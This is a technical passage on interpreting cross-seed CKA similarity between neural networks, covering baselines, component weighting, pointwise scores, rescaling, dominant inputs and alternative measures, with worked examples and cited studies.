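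Sampling error cannot explain the difference between 0.48 and 0.89. With 256 features and 4,500 inputs, the small-sample formula gives an upward bias of at most about 0.03 for the lower score and less than 0.01 for the higher one. The larger limitation is that the evidence comes from three seeds of one small architecture in an artificial world.

The scores near 0 come from a task that asks whether two line segments cross. Models trained on this task alone stayed close to chance, and a linear probe could not recover the cities' coordinates from their features. Models did learn the task when it was combined with any other. A very low cross-seed score may therefore reflect failed training, so it makes sense to first check that every copy trained successfully.

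### The layer and the training objective

Later layers are sometimes less similar across networks than early ones, and sometimes more. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, the early layers were more consistent. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, had similar early layers but different later ones. They also found that networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel during training, were similar overall and differed most in the last convolutional layer.

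In the city models, by contrast, CKA was lower at layer 3 than at layers 4 to 6. The inputs may explain the difference. Early layers of an image network can detect edges and colours, which are useful for almost any image task. A city model receives an identification number one character at a time, so it has to identify the city before it can represent the location.

The training objective clearly affects how a network's representations are arranged. When Park plotted the main principal components of single-task models, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional surface, and the compass-direction task separate clusters. These broad shapes recurred across seeds. There is less evidence about which objectives produce the most similar representations across seeds. Park used three seeds per task in a toy world, which is enough to show that objectives differ,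 but not how two common pre-training methods would compare.

An objective that uses labels may produce similar copies for the same reason a classifier does. Park and colleagues trained their neuron-image networks to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. They describe the similarity between independently trained copies as robust. Linear probes on the eight copies had a mean accuracy of 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. But all the copies were trained to separate the same four classes, and four well-separated clusters could produce a high CKA on their own.

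### When the pattern between layers repeats

A correlation above 0.99 between seeds can describe something other than high similarity between the networks. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) studied whether a language model learns English faster if it first trains on formal logic. Their models had 14 layers and 254 million parameters. The researchers computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within a model to map which layers resemble each other.

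To check whether these maps depended on the seed, they trained models with three seeds for each of four training recipes, using 10 billion tokens of text per run. The maps from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.993 to 0.996, depending on the recipe. Corresponding entries differed by only 0.014 to 0.020 on average.

This shows that the relationships between layers are stable, but not that layer 14 of one copy resembles layer 14 of another, because neither number measures the similarity between features from different copies. Two networks can have identical relationships between their layers even when their corresponding layers are completely dissimilar. For example, suppose that two networks each have three layers, with one feature per layer, and that the features are the uncorrelated patterns $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ from the earlier four-input example.

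| Layer | Network A | Network B | CKA between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | 0 |
| 2 | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | 0 |
| 3 | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | 0 |

Within each network, layers 1 and 2 have a CKA of 1 with each other and a CKA of 0 with layer 3. The two networks' maps of CKA between layers are therefore identical and have a correlation of 1, even though the networks have nothing in common at any corresponding layer.

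With any network, if we shuffle the inputs of one copy in the same way at every layer, its map stays unchanged because the inputs still correspond across its layers. However, its similarity to the other copy would fall to the level expected by chance. Such a map therefore can't show whether two copies arrange the same inputs in the same way.

Architecture alone can make two networks' layer-similarity maps look alike. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in a ResNet's map and traced it to the network's design, in which only some layers add their input back to their output. In three of the four recipes studied by Cheng and colleagues, the models also started from weights learned earlier on symbolic data. Those models may have had more in common than models pre-trained entirely from scratch.

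### Reference values for reading a score

We can't tell how much of a cross-seed CKA of 0.85 comes from training until we know what untrained networks would score. Natsume, Yun and Yeo (2026), in *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning*, provide an example from satellite radar. They pre-trained a convolutional encoder with 27.8 million parameters to fill in hidden parts of radar images, producing eight versions that used between 0% and 100% of the training data.

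They then rescaled every feature to have the same variance and compared each version with the fully trained one, using debiased linear CKA on 384 pooled features from the third of the encoder's four stages. On three of their four test datasets, the untrained encoder scored between 0.64 and 0.70. As the training data grew, the score levelled off at 0.83 to 0.88.

On this scale, a score of 0.85 is only 50% to 58% of the way from the untrained value to a perfect match. Natsume and colleagues attribute the high untrained value to convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels and so produces spatially correlated features even with random weights. The untrained value can be very different for other models and inputs. The city models that failed to learn their task scored near 0, perhaps because a random identification number contains no information about where a city is.

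Results on the fourth radar dataset, which contains images of floods, show why several seeds are useful even when the seed is not the subject of the study. The score was 0.81 with 10% of the training data, fell to 0.73 with 25% and 50%, and rose to 0.86 with 75%. Natsume and colleagues have no confident explanation. Each amount of data had only one encoder, so the dip could be a real effect of the data or ordinary variation between training runs. A few more seeds at each amount would help distinguish the two.

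The closest untrained reference for a cross-seed test is a pair of untrained copies with different initial weights, compared at the same layer. Such pairs can score high. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two randomised versions of a ResNet-18 by adding strong noise to all its weights. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. These values come from 20 images, so plug-in bias may have contributed to them.

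A larger test by the same researchers used the CIFAR-10 test set to compare a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 copies trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. In the first of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of randomised networks, but in each of the last four blocks, none were. The networks in each pair differed in training data as well as seed, so the test does not measure cross-seed similarity. It does show that a reference from an early layer cannot be used for a late one.

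Cui and colleagues argue that such high scores arise because all the networks inherit similarities from the raw inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to stay similar in the first few layers, whatever the weights are. To remove this effect, they subtract a multiple of the inputs' own Gram matrix $K_0$ from each network's Gram matrix:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the value that makes the entries of $K'$ as small as possible in total squared size. They then remove any negative eigenvalues and compute CKA as usual. In the 20-image example, this reduced the score of the randomised pair to 0.43 and that of the trained pair to 0.72, which reversed their order. In the last four blocks of the larger test, it made almost no difference.

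This correction is useful for isolating how much training added to the similarity between copies. But someone who uses the features may not care where the similarity came from, since a linear probe can use structure inherited from the pixels as easily as structure learned in training. Reporting the ordinary score beside an untrained reference shows both kinds of similarity.

Another reference is the similarity score between two layers of the same network, as in the BERT comparison. This works best if the layers are far enough apart that probes perform noticeably differently on them. Adjacent layers can be almost identical, so a cross-seed score below theirs is not necessarily a concern.

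Comparing models trained on different tasks can show whether the similarity between seeds is specific to one training recipe. In the city experiments, two-task models that differed only in seed had CKA scores of at least 0.89, while models trained on different pairs of tasks scored above 0.84. Most of the similarity between seeds therefore seems to come from structure that models learn from several combinations of tasks.

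CKA between seeds can also serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of a training recipe. Cheng and colleagues compared a standard model with models that had first trained on different kinds of symbolic data. They found that, after about 100 billion tokens, the model that had started with logic was less similar to the standard model in its middle layers than the others were. They had one full-length run per recipe. A second standard run with a new seed would show how much of that difference could arise without any change in the recipe.

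## What can differ between seeds when the similarity is high?

Two copies of a network can have a CKA of 0.9999 even when a linear probe can classify every input correctly from one copy's features but not from the other's. CKA weights directions by their variance, so copies that agree on the highest-variance directions score close to 1 even if they differ on the rest. It also combines all inputs into one score, which can hide a minority of inputs that the copies represent very differently. Finally, copies can agree closely on features that are useless for the task.

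### A near-perfect score and a failed probe

In the earlier four-input example, two networks shared a large feature and had unrelated small ones. If we make the shared feature five times larger, network A has the features $(10u_1, u_2)$, network B has $(10u_1, u_3)$, and their CKA is 10,000/10,001. A user wants a linear probe to predict a label given by the sign of $u_2$.

| Input | Label | Features in A | Features in B |
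|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) |
| 2 | − | (5, −0.5) | (5, −0.5) |
| 3 | + | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, −0.5) |
| 4 | − | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) |

In network A, the probe can classify every input by whether its second feature is positive. In network B, the labels follow an exclusive-or pattern, where an input is positive when its two features have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. No straight line separates these two classes. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+b$ for each input, and the feature vectors of the two positive inputs sum to zero, so their results add up to $2b$. The same is true of the two negative inputs. A perfect probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, but the two sums are equal. The best linear probe on network B therefore classifies three of the four inputs correctly.

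The high score is not a small-sample error. It stays the same with 1,000 inputs at each of the four positions, and debiased CKA on the original four inputs is 0.9998. Network B still encodes the label, since a probe with a hidden layer could work it out from the two signs. But someone who chose a linear probe because it worked well on network A would get a much worse result from network B, and could not tell this from the CKA score.

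### How little a small component counts

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much a single principal component affects the score. They replaced one component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance and compared the result with the original. If $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of the replaced component, then

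$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=1-d\,p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the component's share of the variance and *d* is the participation ratio. The second form follows from the definition of *d*. Measured scores on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains matched the prediction well.

With a participation ratio of 10, scrambling a component that holds 5% of the variance lowers CKA by 0.025, and scrambling one that holds 1% lowers it by 0.001. If twenty of these 1% components were unrelated between two extractors that agreed on everything else, CKA would still be 0.98, even though those components make up a fifth of the variance. Bures similarity would be about 0.80, because it depends on the variance itself rather than its square.

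Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a high score guarantees that useful information is present. They started with random numbers and adjusted them to maximise CKA with recordings from the frontal eye field, a brain region involved in eye movements. The recordings came from monkeys judging either the colour or the motion of moving dots, and a linear classifier was used to decode which of the two mattered on each trial. Even when CKA was close to 1, the classifier did worse on the artificial data than on the recordings. Training does not optimise a network's CKA with another seed, so the experiment shows that a high score can occur when task information is harder to decode, but not how often this happens between seeds.

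Rare events are especially easy to miss. A feature that is 1 for half of inputs and 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.25. If it is 1 for only one input in 1,000, its variance is about 250 times smaller and its weight in CKA about 63,000 times smaller. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that the directions of greatest variance need not be the ones that matter for a decision. Its examples include fraud detection, where undetected frauds cause the losses. Two copies could therefore agree on ordinary transactions but differ in how well they pick out fraudulent ones, with almost no effect on their CKA.

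In large language models, a few directions can determine most of the CKA score. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked CKA from layer to layer in chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. CKA closely followed changes in the top three principal components, but the pattern disappeared when the analysis covered the top ten. The paper compared layers within one model, but CKA weights components the same way when it compares seeds.

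### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues measured how much useful information a network can lose before CKA changes notably. They deleted the principal components of a layer in a pre-trained BERT-Base model one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they computed the CKA distance between the reduced layer and the original, and trained a linear probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance exceeded the average between copies trained from different seeds.

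The table gives the results for the last layer, which has 768 components. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Distance | Components deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | About 350 | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| One minus linear CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

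A version of BERT that kept only about 23 of its 768 directions had as high a CKA similarity to the original as a full BERT trained from another seed. But removing the other directions cut the probe's advantage over guessing from 30 percentage points to 13.

Projection-weighted CCA detected the loss earliest, but it was also the most sensitive to a change of seed in the layer comparison. Procrustes distance falls between projection-weighted CCA and CKA, which is one reason to report it alongside CKA.

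Deletion is a slightly gentler change than the one we would expect between seeds. When a layer loses components, its comparison with itself shrinks too, and CKA with the original becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Deleting small components lowers CKA about half as much as replacing them with unrelated ones. A second seed would normally have other small components instead of none, so CKA is somewhat more sensitive to seed differences than the deletion test suggests. The order of deletion also matters a great deal. In an experiment in *Geometric Stability*, removing only the leading component lowered CKA with the original to 0.27. By the formula above, this implies that one direction held about 93% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

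The BERT test shows that if one copy had been much worse, CKA could not have revealed it. The test does not show that real copies differ in what a probe can read from them, and they barely differed on the tasks that Ding and colleagues used.

### The directions that copies share

Kornblith and colleagues went beyond the similarity score and examined which directions two copies of a network share. They multiplied each eigenvector of network A's centred Gram matrix by network B's centred Gram matrix. A's own matrix only scales the eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If B's matrix produces a vector of similar length and direction, both networks arrange the inputs in much the same way along that component.

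In the four-input example, both Gram matrices multiply $u_1$ by 100, so the networks share that direction completely. Network A's matrix leaves $u_2$ unchanged, but network B's maps it to zero because B has no feature that varies in that pattern. CKA combines the two results into a score of 0.9999, but examining each eigenvector separately shows that the networks share only one of A's two directions.

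Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 classifiers share about ten directions in a pooled layer with 64 features. They inferred this from the two networks' Gram matrices, which had similar effects only on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The ten categories alone could account for most of that agreement. If every image were at the average position of its category, the centred features would span at most nine directions. The copies also agreed to some extent within categories, but the comparison of eigenvectors provides no evidence that they shared most of the remaining 50 or so directions.

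Someone who uses such a classifier as a feature extractor may need those directions. The features of any copy should distinguish a photograph of a dog from one of a lorry, but which way the dog is facing had no bearing on the training labels, so training put less pressure on the copies to represent it in the same way, or at all. Networks pre-trained without labels may share many more directions, because no list of categories limits them. The number of shared directions has to be measured, because CKA can be high even when that number is small.

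Directions may also be too coarse a unit of comparison. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) argue that two representations can be similar while containing different features. They use this claim to motivate the method in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, which follows individual features through training, but they did not test it across seeds.

### Inputs that the copies represent differently

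A high score can also hide disagreement about particular inputs. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a score for each input separately. Row *i* of a Gram matrix lists how similar input *i* is to every input in the sample. The pointwise score is the cosine of the angle between that row in one network and the same row in the other:

$$s_i=\frac{K_i\cdot L_i}{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert L_i\rVert}.$$

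An input's similarity score is high when the input has the same position relative to the other inputs in both networks. In experiments by Kolling and colleagues, images with higher scores had more of the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

CKA is a weighted sum of these pointwise scores:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert L_i\rVert}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}.$$

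CKA gives more weight to inputs whose features lie far from the average along the large principal components. If an input's features move halfway towards the average in both networks, its weight falls to about a quarter. An ambiguous image that lies between several clusters, close to the average, may therefore have little effect on the score, even though networks trained from different seeds are likely to differ on such images.

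Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initial weights, and compared the layer before the output. CKA for such pairs is above 0.9, but on average over three pairs, 710 of the 10,000 test images had a pointwise score below 0.85. A minority of that size has little effect on the overall score. If 9,290 images scored 0.97 and the other 710 only 0.60, the plain average would still be 0.94.

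The low-scoring images were the ones on which the two classifiers disagreed most often, and most of them were misclassified.

Unusual inputs were also more likely to score low. When Kolling and colleagues distorted a tenth of the test images, those images scored lower than the untouched ones for every type of distortion they show. Copies that agree on typical training images may therefore agree less on images from a different camera or of a different kind of subject. All these networks were classifiers trained with labels, so the share of low-scoring inputs could be quite different for a pre-trained extractor. However, the calculation needs no labels and uses the same Gram matrices as CKA.

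### Copies can agree on the wrong thing

Comparing seeds can only reveal differences that the seed causes. All the copies have the same training data, architecture and objective, so a fault in any of these can affect every copy in the same way. Suppose most scans of sick patients in a training set come from one hospital, whose machine leaves a faint mark in the corner. Every copy may learn to detect the mark. Their features will then separate scans with the mark from scans without it and give a high CKA, and probes trained on those features will all fail at a hospital with a different machine.

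The shared feature can also be accurate but irrelevant. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) examined three image encoders pre-trained without labels (DINOv2, SimDINOv2 and iBOT) in a simulated maze that an agent has to navigate. In all three, the first principal component explained a large share of the variance and tracked the background and other distractions that don't help with navigation. The paper cautions that this may not hold for every encoder or environment. Where it does hold, most of the CKA between two copies could come from how they both represent the background, while the features the agent needs are in smaller components.

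The randomised networks of Cui and colleagues, whose first layers scored 0.99 without any useful training, are an extreme case.

High similarity would be even weaker evidence of quality if training aimed for it directly. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, tried something close to this with EEG recordings from 19 people. They trained a network to identify whether a person was imagining moving their left hand, right hand, both hands, feet or tongue, and added a term to the loss that rewarded high CKA between different people's representations. They then used a rank correlation between people on held-out data to measure whether the same pairs of movements were close together or far apart in different people's representations.

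| Weight of the CKA term | Rise in CKA during training | Agreement between people on held-out data | Accuracy (chance 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.153 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.170 | 0.239 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.234 |
| 30 | 0.039 | 0.135 | 0.236 |

The extra term raised CKA on the training data but did not consistently improve agreement on held-out data. The apparent fall from 0.153 to 0.135 is too small to interpret, because the standard deviation across three training seeds without the extra term was 0.085. The study compares people rather than seeds and uses only one architecture, so it suggests a possible problem between seeds but doesn't test for it directly. If a training recipe includes a term that encourages copies to be similar, a tester should at least compute their similarity on data not used in training.

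Notaro and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which the true agreement between twelve groups was 0.30. Adjusting each group's features to have the same variances and correlations raised the measured agreement from 0.46 to 0.84. The adjustment made the groups look alike without uncovering any structure they really shared.

### When small components are noise

CKA deliberately gives small components little weight. If those components are mostly noise, as Ding and colleagues suspect, a score that gave them full weight would show large differences between equally useful copies.

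The deletion test on BERT partly supports this defence. Removing the smallest 55% of components, more than 400 directions, lowered the probe's accuracy by only five percentage points. The largest 23 or so components alone were enough for 13 of the 30 points above chance. In the brain recordings that Cloos and colleagues studied, removing the smallest components even made the task slightly easier to decode.

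The way people train probes can also make small components matter less. Because gradient descent learns first along directions of high variance, a probe that stops training early may hardly use the others. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. In ridge regression, a linear probe with such a penalty, the part of the prediction that relies on a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor

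$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha},$$

where α is the strength of the penalty. In network A from the start of this section, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. With α = 10, the probe would recover 91% of a signal carried by the large feature but only 9% of one carried by the small feature. For such a probe, a difference between copies in the small feature would matter much less.

This protection weakens as the user collects more labelled examples. With 400 inputs spread evenly over the same four positions, the small feature's eigenvalue rises from 1 to 100, and the probe recovers 91% of the feature's signal with the same penalty. Two copies that seem interchangeable with a few dozen labels might therefore differ clearly with thousands.

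Small components are not always noise, even in a network that has learned its task perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which is a four-digit version of exclusive-or. The trained networks reported both without error on new strings.

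However, the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy fact, while the hard fact appeared in later components. Teaching the networks the hard fact first reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. If one copy had learned both facts and another only the easy one, their main components could look almost the same and their CKA could still be high.

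The defence of CKA's weighting is therefore strongest when the new task depends on broad distinctions that already dominate the features, and when labels are few or the probe has a strong penalty. It is weak for rare events, for properties that are hard to compute, and for features whose largest components describe the background. A user with some labelled data can check which case applies by deleting the small components from one copy and retraining the probe. If accuracy hardly changes, the components that CKA gives little weight contributed little in that copy. If accuracy drops, a high CKA between copies is little evidence that another seed would serve the task as well.

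## What can stay the same between seeds when the similarity is low?

CKA between two copies can fall almost to zero even when a linear probe can learn exactly the same things from both. The copies may hold the same features at different scales, or a few inputs may lie so far from the rest that they determine the score. But some low scores come from a failed run or from copies that kept different information, so a tester needs to find the cause of a low score.

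### The same features at different scales

Suppose that, on the four inputs used earlier, network A has the features $(10u_1, u_2)$ and network B has $(u_1, 10u_2)$. Each has one component with an eigenvalue of 100 and one with an eigenvalue of 1, but A's large component is B's small one. Their CKA is

$$\frac{100\times 1+1\times 100}{100^2+1^2}=\frac{200}{10{,}001}\approx 0.02.$$

An unpenalised linear probe can learn the same functions from both networks in the earlier example, where two features have their sizes exchanged. Weights of $(w_1, w_2)$ on A give the same outputs as weights of $(10w_1, w_2/10)$ on B.

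Other methods are sensitive to the scales. The ridge probe described earlier would recover most of a signal carried by $u_1$ from A but little of it from B, and the reverse for $u_2$. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest known example, would match input 1 with input 2 in A and with input 3 in B. Fine-tuning may also differ, because gradient descent on a new output layer initially learns 100 times faster from A's first feature than from its second, and the reverse is true for B. Long fine-tuning could remove the difference, since it can rescale the features.

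Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how freely a network's hidden features can vary while its outputs stay the same. In a two-layer linear network, we can multiply the hidden features by any invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse without changing the outputs. Requiring the network to be accurate on new data or robust to input noise does not limit this freedom.

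Robustness to noise in the weights favours solutions with small hidden features and small output weights. In those solutions, the training data determine the arrangement of inputs up to rotation and reflection, so two such copies would have a CKA of 1 on the training inputs. Solutions with the smallest total weights also have a unique arrangement, but it can differ from that of the noise-robust solutions. Two copies trained with different kinds of regularisation could therefore compute the same function and still have a CKA below 1.

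These proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found that the hidden activations of a network with ReLU units can also change without changing its predictions. They altered the activations for 1,024 images of handwritten digits until the table of activations looked like a picture of two elephants, and the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Nothing in ordinary training pushes activations towards such a pattern, and training that favours small weights makes arbitrary rescaling less likely.

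Duplicating a feature is another way to change its scale. *Contravariance Theory* describes a network that holds many copies of one feature and divides the original output weight among them, which leaves the output unchanged. If network A has the features $u_1$ and $u_2$, and network B has *M* copies of $u_1$ and one of $u_2$, their linear CKA is

$$\frac{M+1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{M^2+1}}.$$

This falls from 1 towards 0.71 as *M* grows. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats duplication and scaling together because both change only the weight of each feature in the Gram matrix.

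Such changes also make a useful controlled test. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out that the inputs and outputs stay fixed, so any change in a score must come from the hidden coordinates. The score depends heavily on the size of the rescaling. If the factor of 10 in the opening example were 1.25, CKA would be about 0.91 instead of 0.02. Moderate rescaling may therefore explain a score of 0.9, but a score of 0.02 requires a much more extreme change.

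### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when part of a dataset moves. Take a centred table of features, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, and shift all the others by a distance *c* in the same direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original table and the shifted one approaches

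$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

where *m* is the mean feature vector of the inputs that stayed, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and *d* is the participation ratio of the original table.

After a large enough shift, the new table varies along almost nothing except the shift, so its Gram matrix shows only which inputs moved. The limit measures how strongly the original features already separated those inputs from the rest:

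- **The size of the group** enters through ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 if half of the inputs stay and close to 0 if few do.
- **The position of the group** enters through the ratio of squared lengths. It is zero if the inputs that stayed were centred on the overall average, because the original features then had no average difference between the two groups.
- **The spread of the variance** enters through √*d*. If the original variance covers many directions, the original table's comparison with itself is smaller relative to its total variance, so the same separation between groups counts for more.

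The four-input network with features $(2u_1, u_2)$ shows how much the choice of inputs matters.

| Inputs that move | Original feature that separates them from the rest | CKA after a very large shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The large one | 0.97 |
| 1 and 3 | The small one | 0.24 |
| 1 and 4 | Neither | 0 |

Suppose the shift in the last row is along a third feature that was previously zero for every input. The new table still contains the two original features unchanged, and a probe can give the third a weight of zero, yet the CKA between the old and new tables is 0.

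**A single outlier** can make CKA low even when all the other inputs keep their positions relative to each other. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, CKA approaches about 0.0007 as the outlier moves further away. But if the outlier moves in a direction the network did not otherwise use, it has to move about 38 times the typical length of a feature vector before CKA falls to 0.71. If 100 inputs move together, a shift of about four times the typical length is enough.

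**A shift that preserves linear separability** is just as easy to construct. A linear classifier with weights *w* computes $w\cdot x$, so shifting *x* in a direction *v* at right angles to *w* doesn't change the output. One class can move any distance along *v*, and the same boundary will separate the two classes by the same margin. With ten classes and 64 features, there are at least 54 dimensions in which a shift leaves every class's output unchanged.

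### Changing the score on purpose

Davari and colleagues tested these shifts on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the features of 10,000 training images from the last layer before the output and found linear boundaries that classified about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved the features of one class at a time without crossing those boundaries. CKA between the original and moved features fell quickly to 0, while the same classifier remained over 90% accurate on both.

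In another experiment, they continued to train a CIFAR-10 network with two extra loss terms. One pushed the CKA between its layers towards a chosen target, and the other kept the outputs close to those of the original network. They repeated this with Gaussian kernels and with a vision transformer. The table gives test accuracy.

| Network and kernel | Before | After making all layers similar | After making all layers dissimilar |
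|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, Gaussian, σ = 0.8 of the median distance | 85.9% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, Gaussian, σ = 0.4 | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

With the linear kernel, the convolutional network lost half a percentage point of accuracy or less. Its average accuracy on distorted images fell only from 66.0% to 65.5% after the layers became dissimilar. The map of CKA between layers could even be made to resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while accuracy fell by 0.6 points or less.

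The bottom two rows show that lowering CKA can reduce performance. The transformer lost 3.5 points when its layers became dissimilar but almost nothing when they became similar.

All these scores compare layers within a single network, and the network was trained directly to produce them. They show that CKA can change without a matching change in behaviour, but not that changing the seed has this effect. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problematic changes may be absent in many applications. However, one result suggests that the change described by the theorem can arise during training. When training had made all the layers similar, a group of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest, although the training target did not specify how the layers should become similar.

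### Dominant inputs in trained networks

Ordinary training can produce similar shifts. Very wide or deep networks often have a long run of consecutive layers whose representations are almost identical, which shows up as a bright block on a map of CKA between layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*.

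Within a block, the first principal component holds most of the variance. Most images have small values along it, but a few have values orders of magnitude above the median. In one copy of a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, these few images had blue backgrounds, while in another copy with a different seed they had white backgrounds. In each copy, a plain image of that background colour produced larger activations than the photographs did, but a plain image of the other copy's colour did not.

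If one component holds nearly all the variance in each copy, CKA is close to the squared correlation between those two components. Copies whose dominant components single out different images therefore score near zero, even if their remaining components match. Suppose the first component holds 60% of the variance in each copy and is unrelated to anything in the other. If the remaining 40% is identical in both copies and spread equally over 20 directions, their CKA is still only 0.02.

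Nguyen and colleagues found that copies with different seeds were highly dissimilar, especially in the layers that form the block. Changing the seed changed the largest component, yet the network's accuracy stayed at 94.4%, with a reported variation of less than 0.1 points. By contrast, Kornblith and colleagues found that copies of small classifiers shared mainly their largest components.

Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three copies examined, and in one of them 1% was enough. That test compares layers within each copy, so it does not prove that different seeds arrange the remaining images alike. Changing the training gives better evidence. When Nguyen and colleagues penalised any first principal component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and copies became more similar across seeds. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed the same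 or rose slightly. Starting from a pre-trained network also made copies more similar.

These were large image classifiers trained on small datasets, and the blocks were in their hidden layers. The problem may be rarer in extractors pre-trained on very large datasets, or in their final layers.

A single oversized feature can have the same effect as a group of dominant inputs. If one of 768 uncorrelated features has a standard deviation 50 times that of the others, it accounts for about 77% of the variance but 99.99% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. The CKA of two such copies is then almost exactly the squared correlation between their oversized features, and the other 767 features have almost no effect on it. As noted earlier, three components largely determined CKA between layers of LLaMA-2, which suggests that large language models can come close to this case, though that comparison did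 not involve different seeds.

### Remedies and their costs

**Leaving out dominant inputs** is the most direct remedy, and comparing the score before and after shows how much those inputs mattered. But the copies must all be compared on the same inputs, so the tester has to leave out any image that dominates in any copy. If 10% of the images dominated in each of ten copies, independently of the other copies, only about 35% of the images would remain. The excluded images may also be the important ones, such as the rare abnormal scans in a medical dataset.

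Standardising the features, which gives each one a variance of 1, turns both $(10u_1, u_2)$ and $(u_1, 10u_2)$ into $(u_1, u_2)$ and raises their CKA from 0.02 to 1. However, the result depends on the coordinates. If we first rotate network B's features by 45 degrees, their variances become equal, so standardising them does not undo the stretch and CKA reaches only 0.71. Standardising also gives a nearly constant, noisy feature as much weight as a useful one. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so it undoes any stretch. But for networks of equal width, it also turns CKA into the mean squared canonical correlation, which has the weaknesses that led researchers to replace CCA.

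**A Gaussian kernel** helps only if it is narrow. Davari and colleagues generated two clouds of 10,000 points each and moved one away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with wide Gaussian kernels, but it did not change with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance. That bandwidth also did worst of the three at matching layers in the original tests of CKA. A kernel this narrow responds only to close neighbours, so *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* uses it to measure local similarity and linear CKA to measure global similarity.

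**Nearest-neighbour scores** replace the bandwidth with a fixed number of neighbours. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) tested two such scores. One, kCKA, keeps only the similarities between each input and its *k* nearest neighbours. The other, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), also scales these similarities so that they add up to the same total for every input, which limits the influence of a lone outlier. When two clouds of points moved apart, CKA fell, while kCKA and MKA levelled off at a higher value. MKA was also much less sensitive than kCKA to the choice of *k*.

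However, these scores largely ignore how distant groups lie relative to one another, which a linear probe uses. They don't solve the problem of rescaled features either, since input 1 has a different nearest neighbour in each of the two networks that opened this section. On a benchmark with six tests of similarity measures, MKA had the best average rank for image models, but ordinary CKA was clearly best for language models. Islam and colleagues also compared ten copies of ResNet-18 trained from different initial weights. CKA showed large blocks of similar layers across copies, while in MKA the blocks disappeared from the later layers. MKA can therefore show differences between seeds that CKA misses, but it is not simply a corrected CKA.

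### When a low score is a warning

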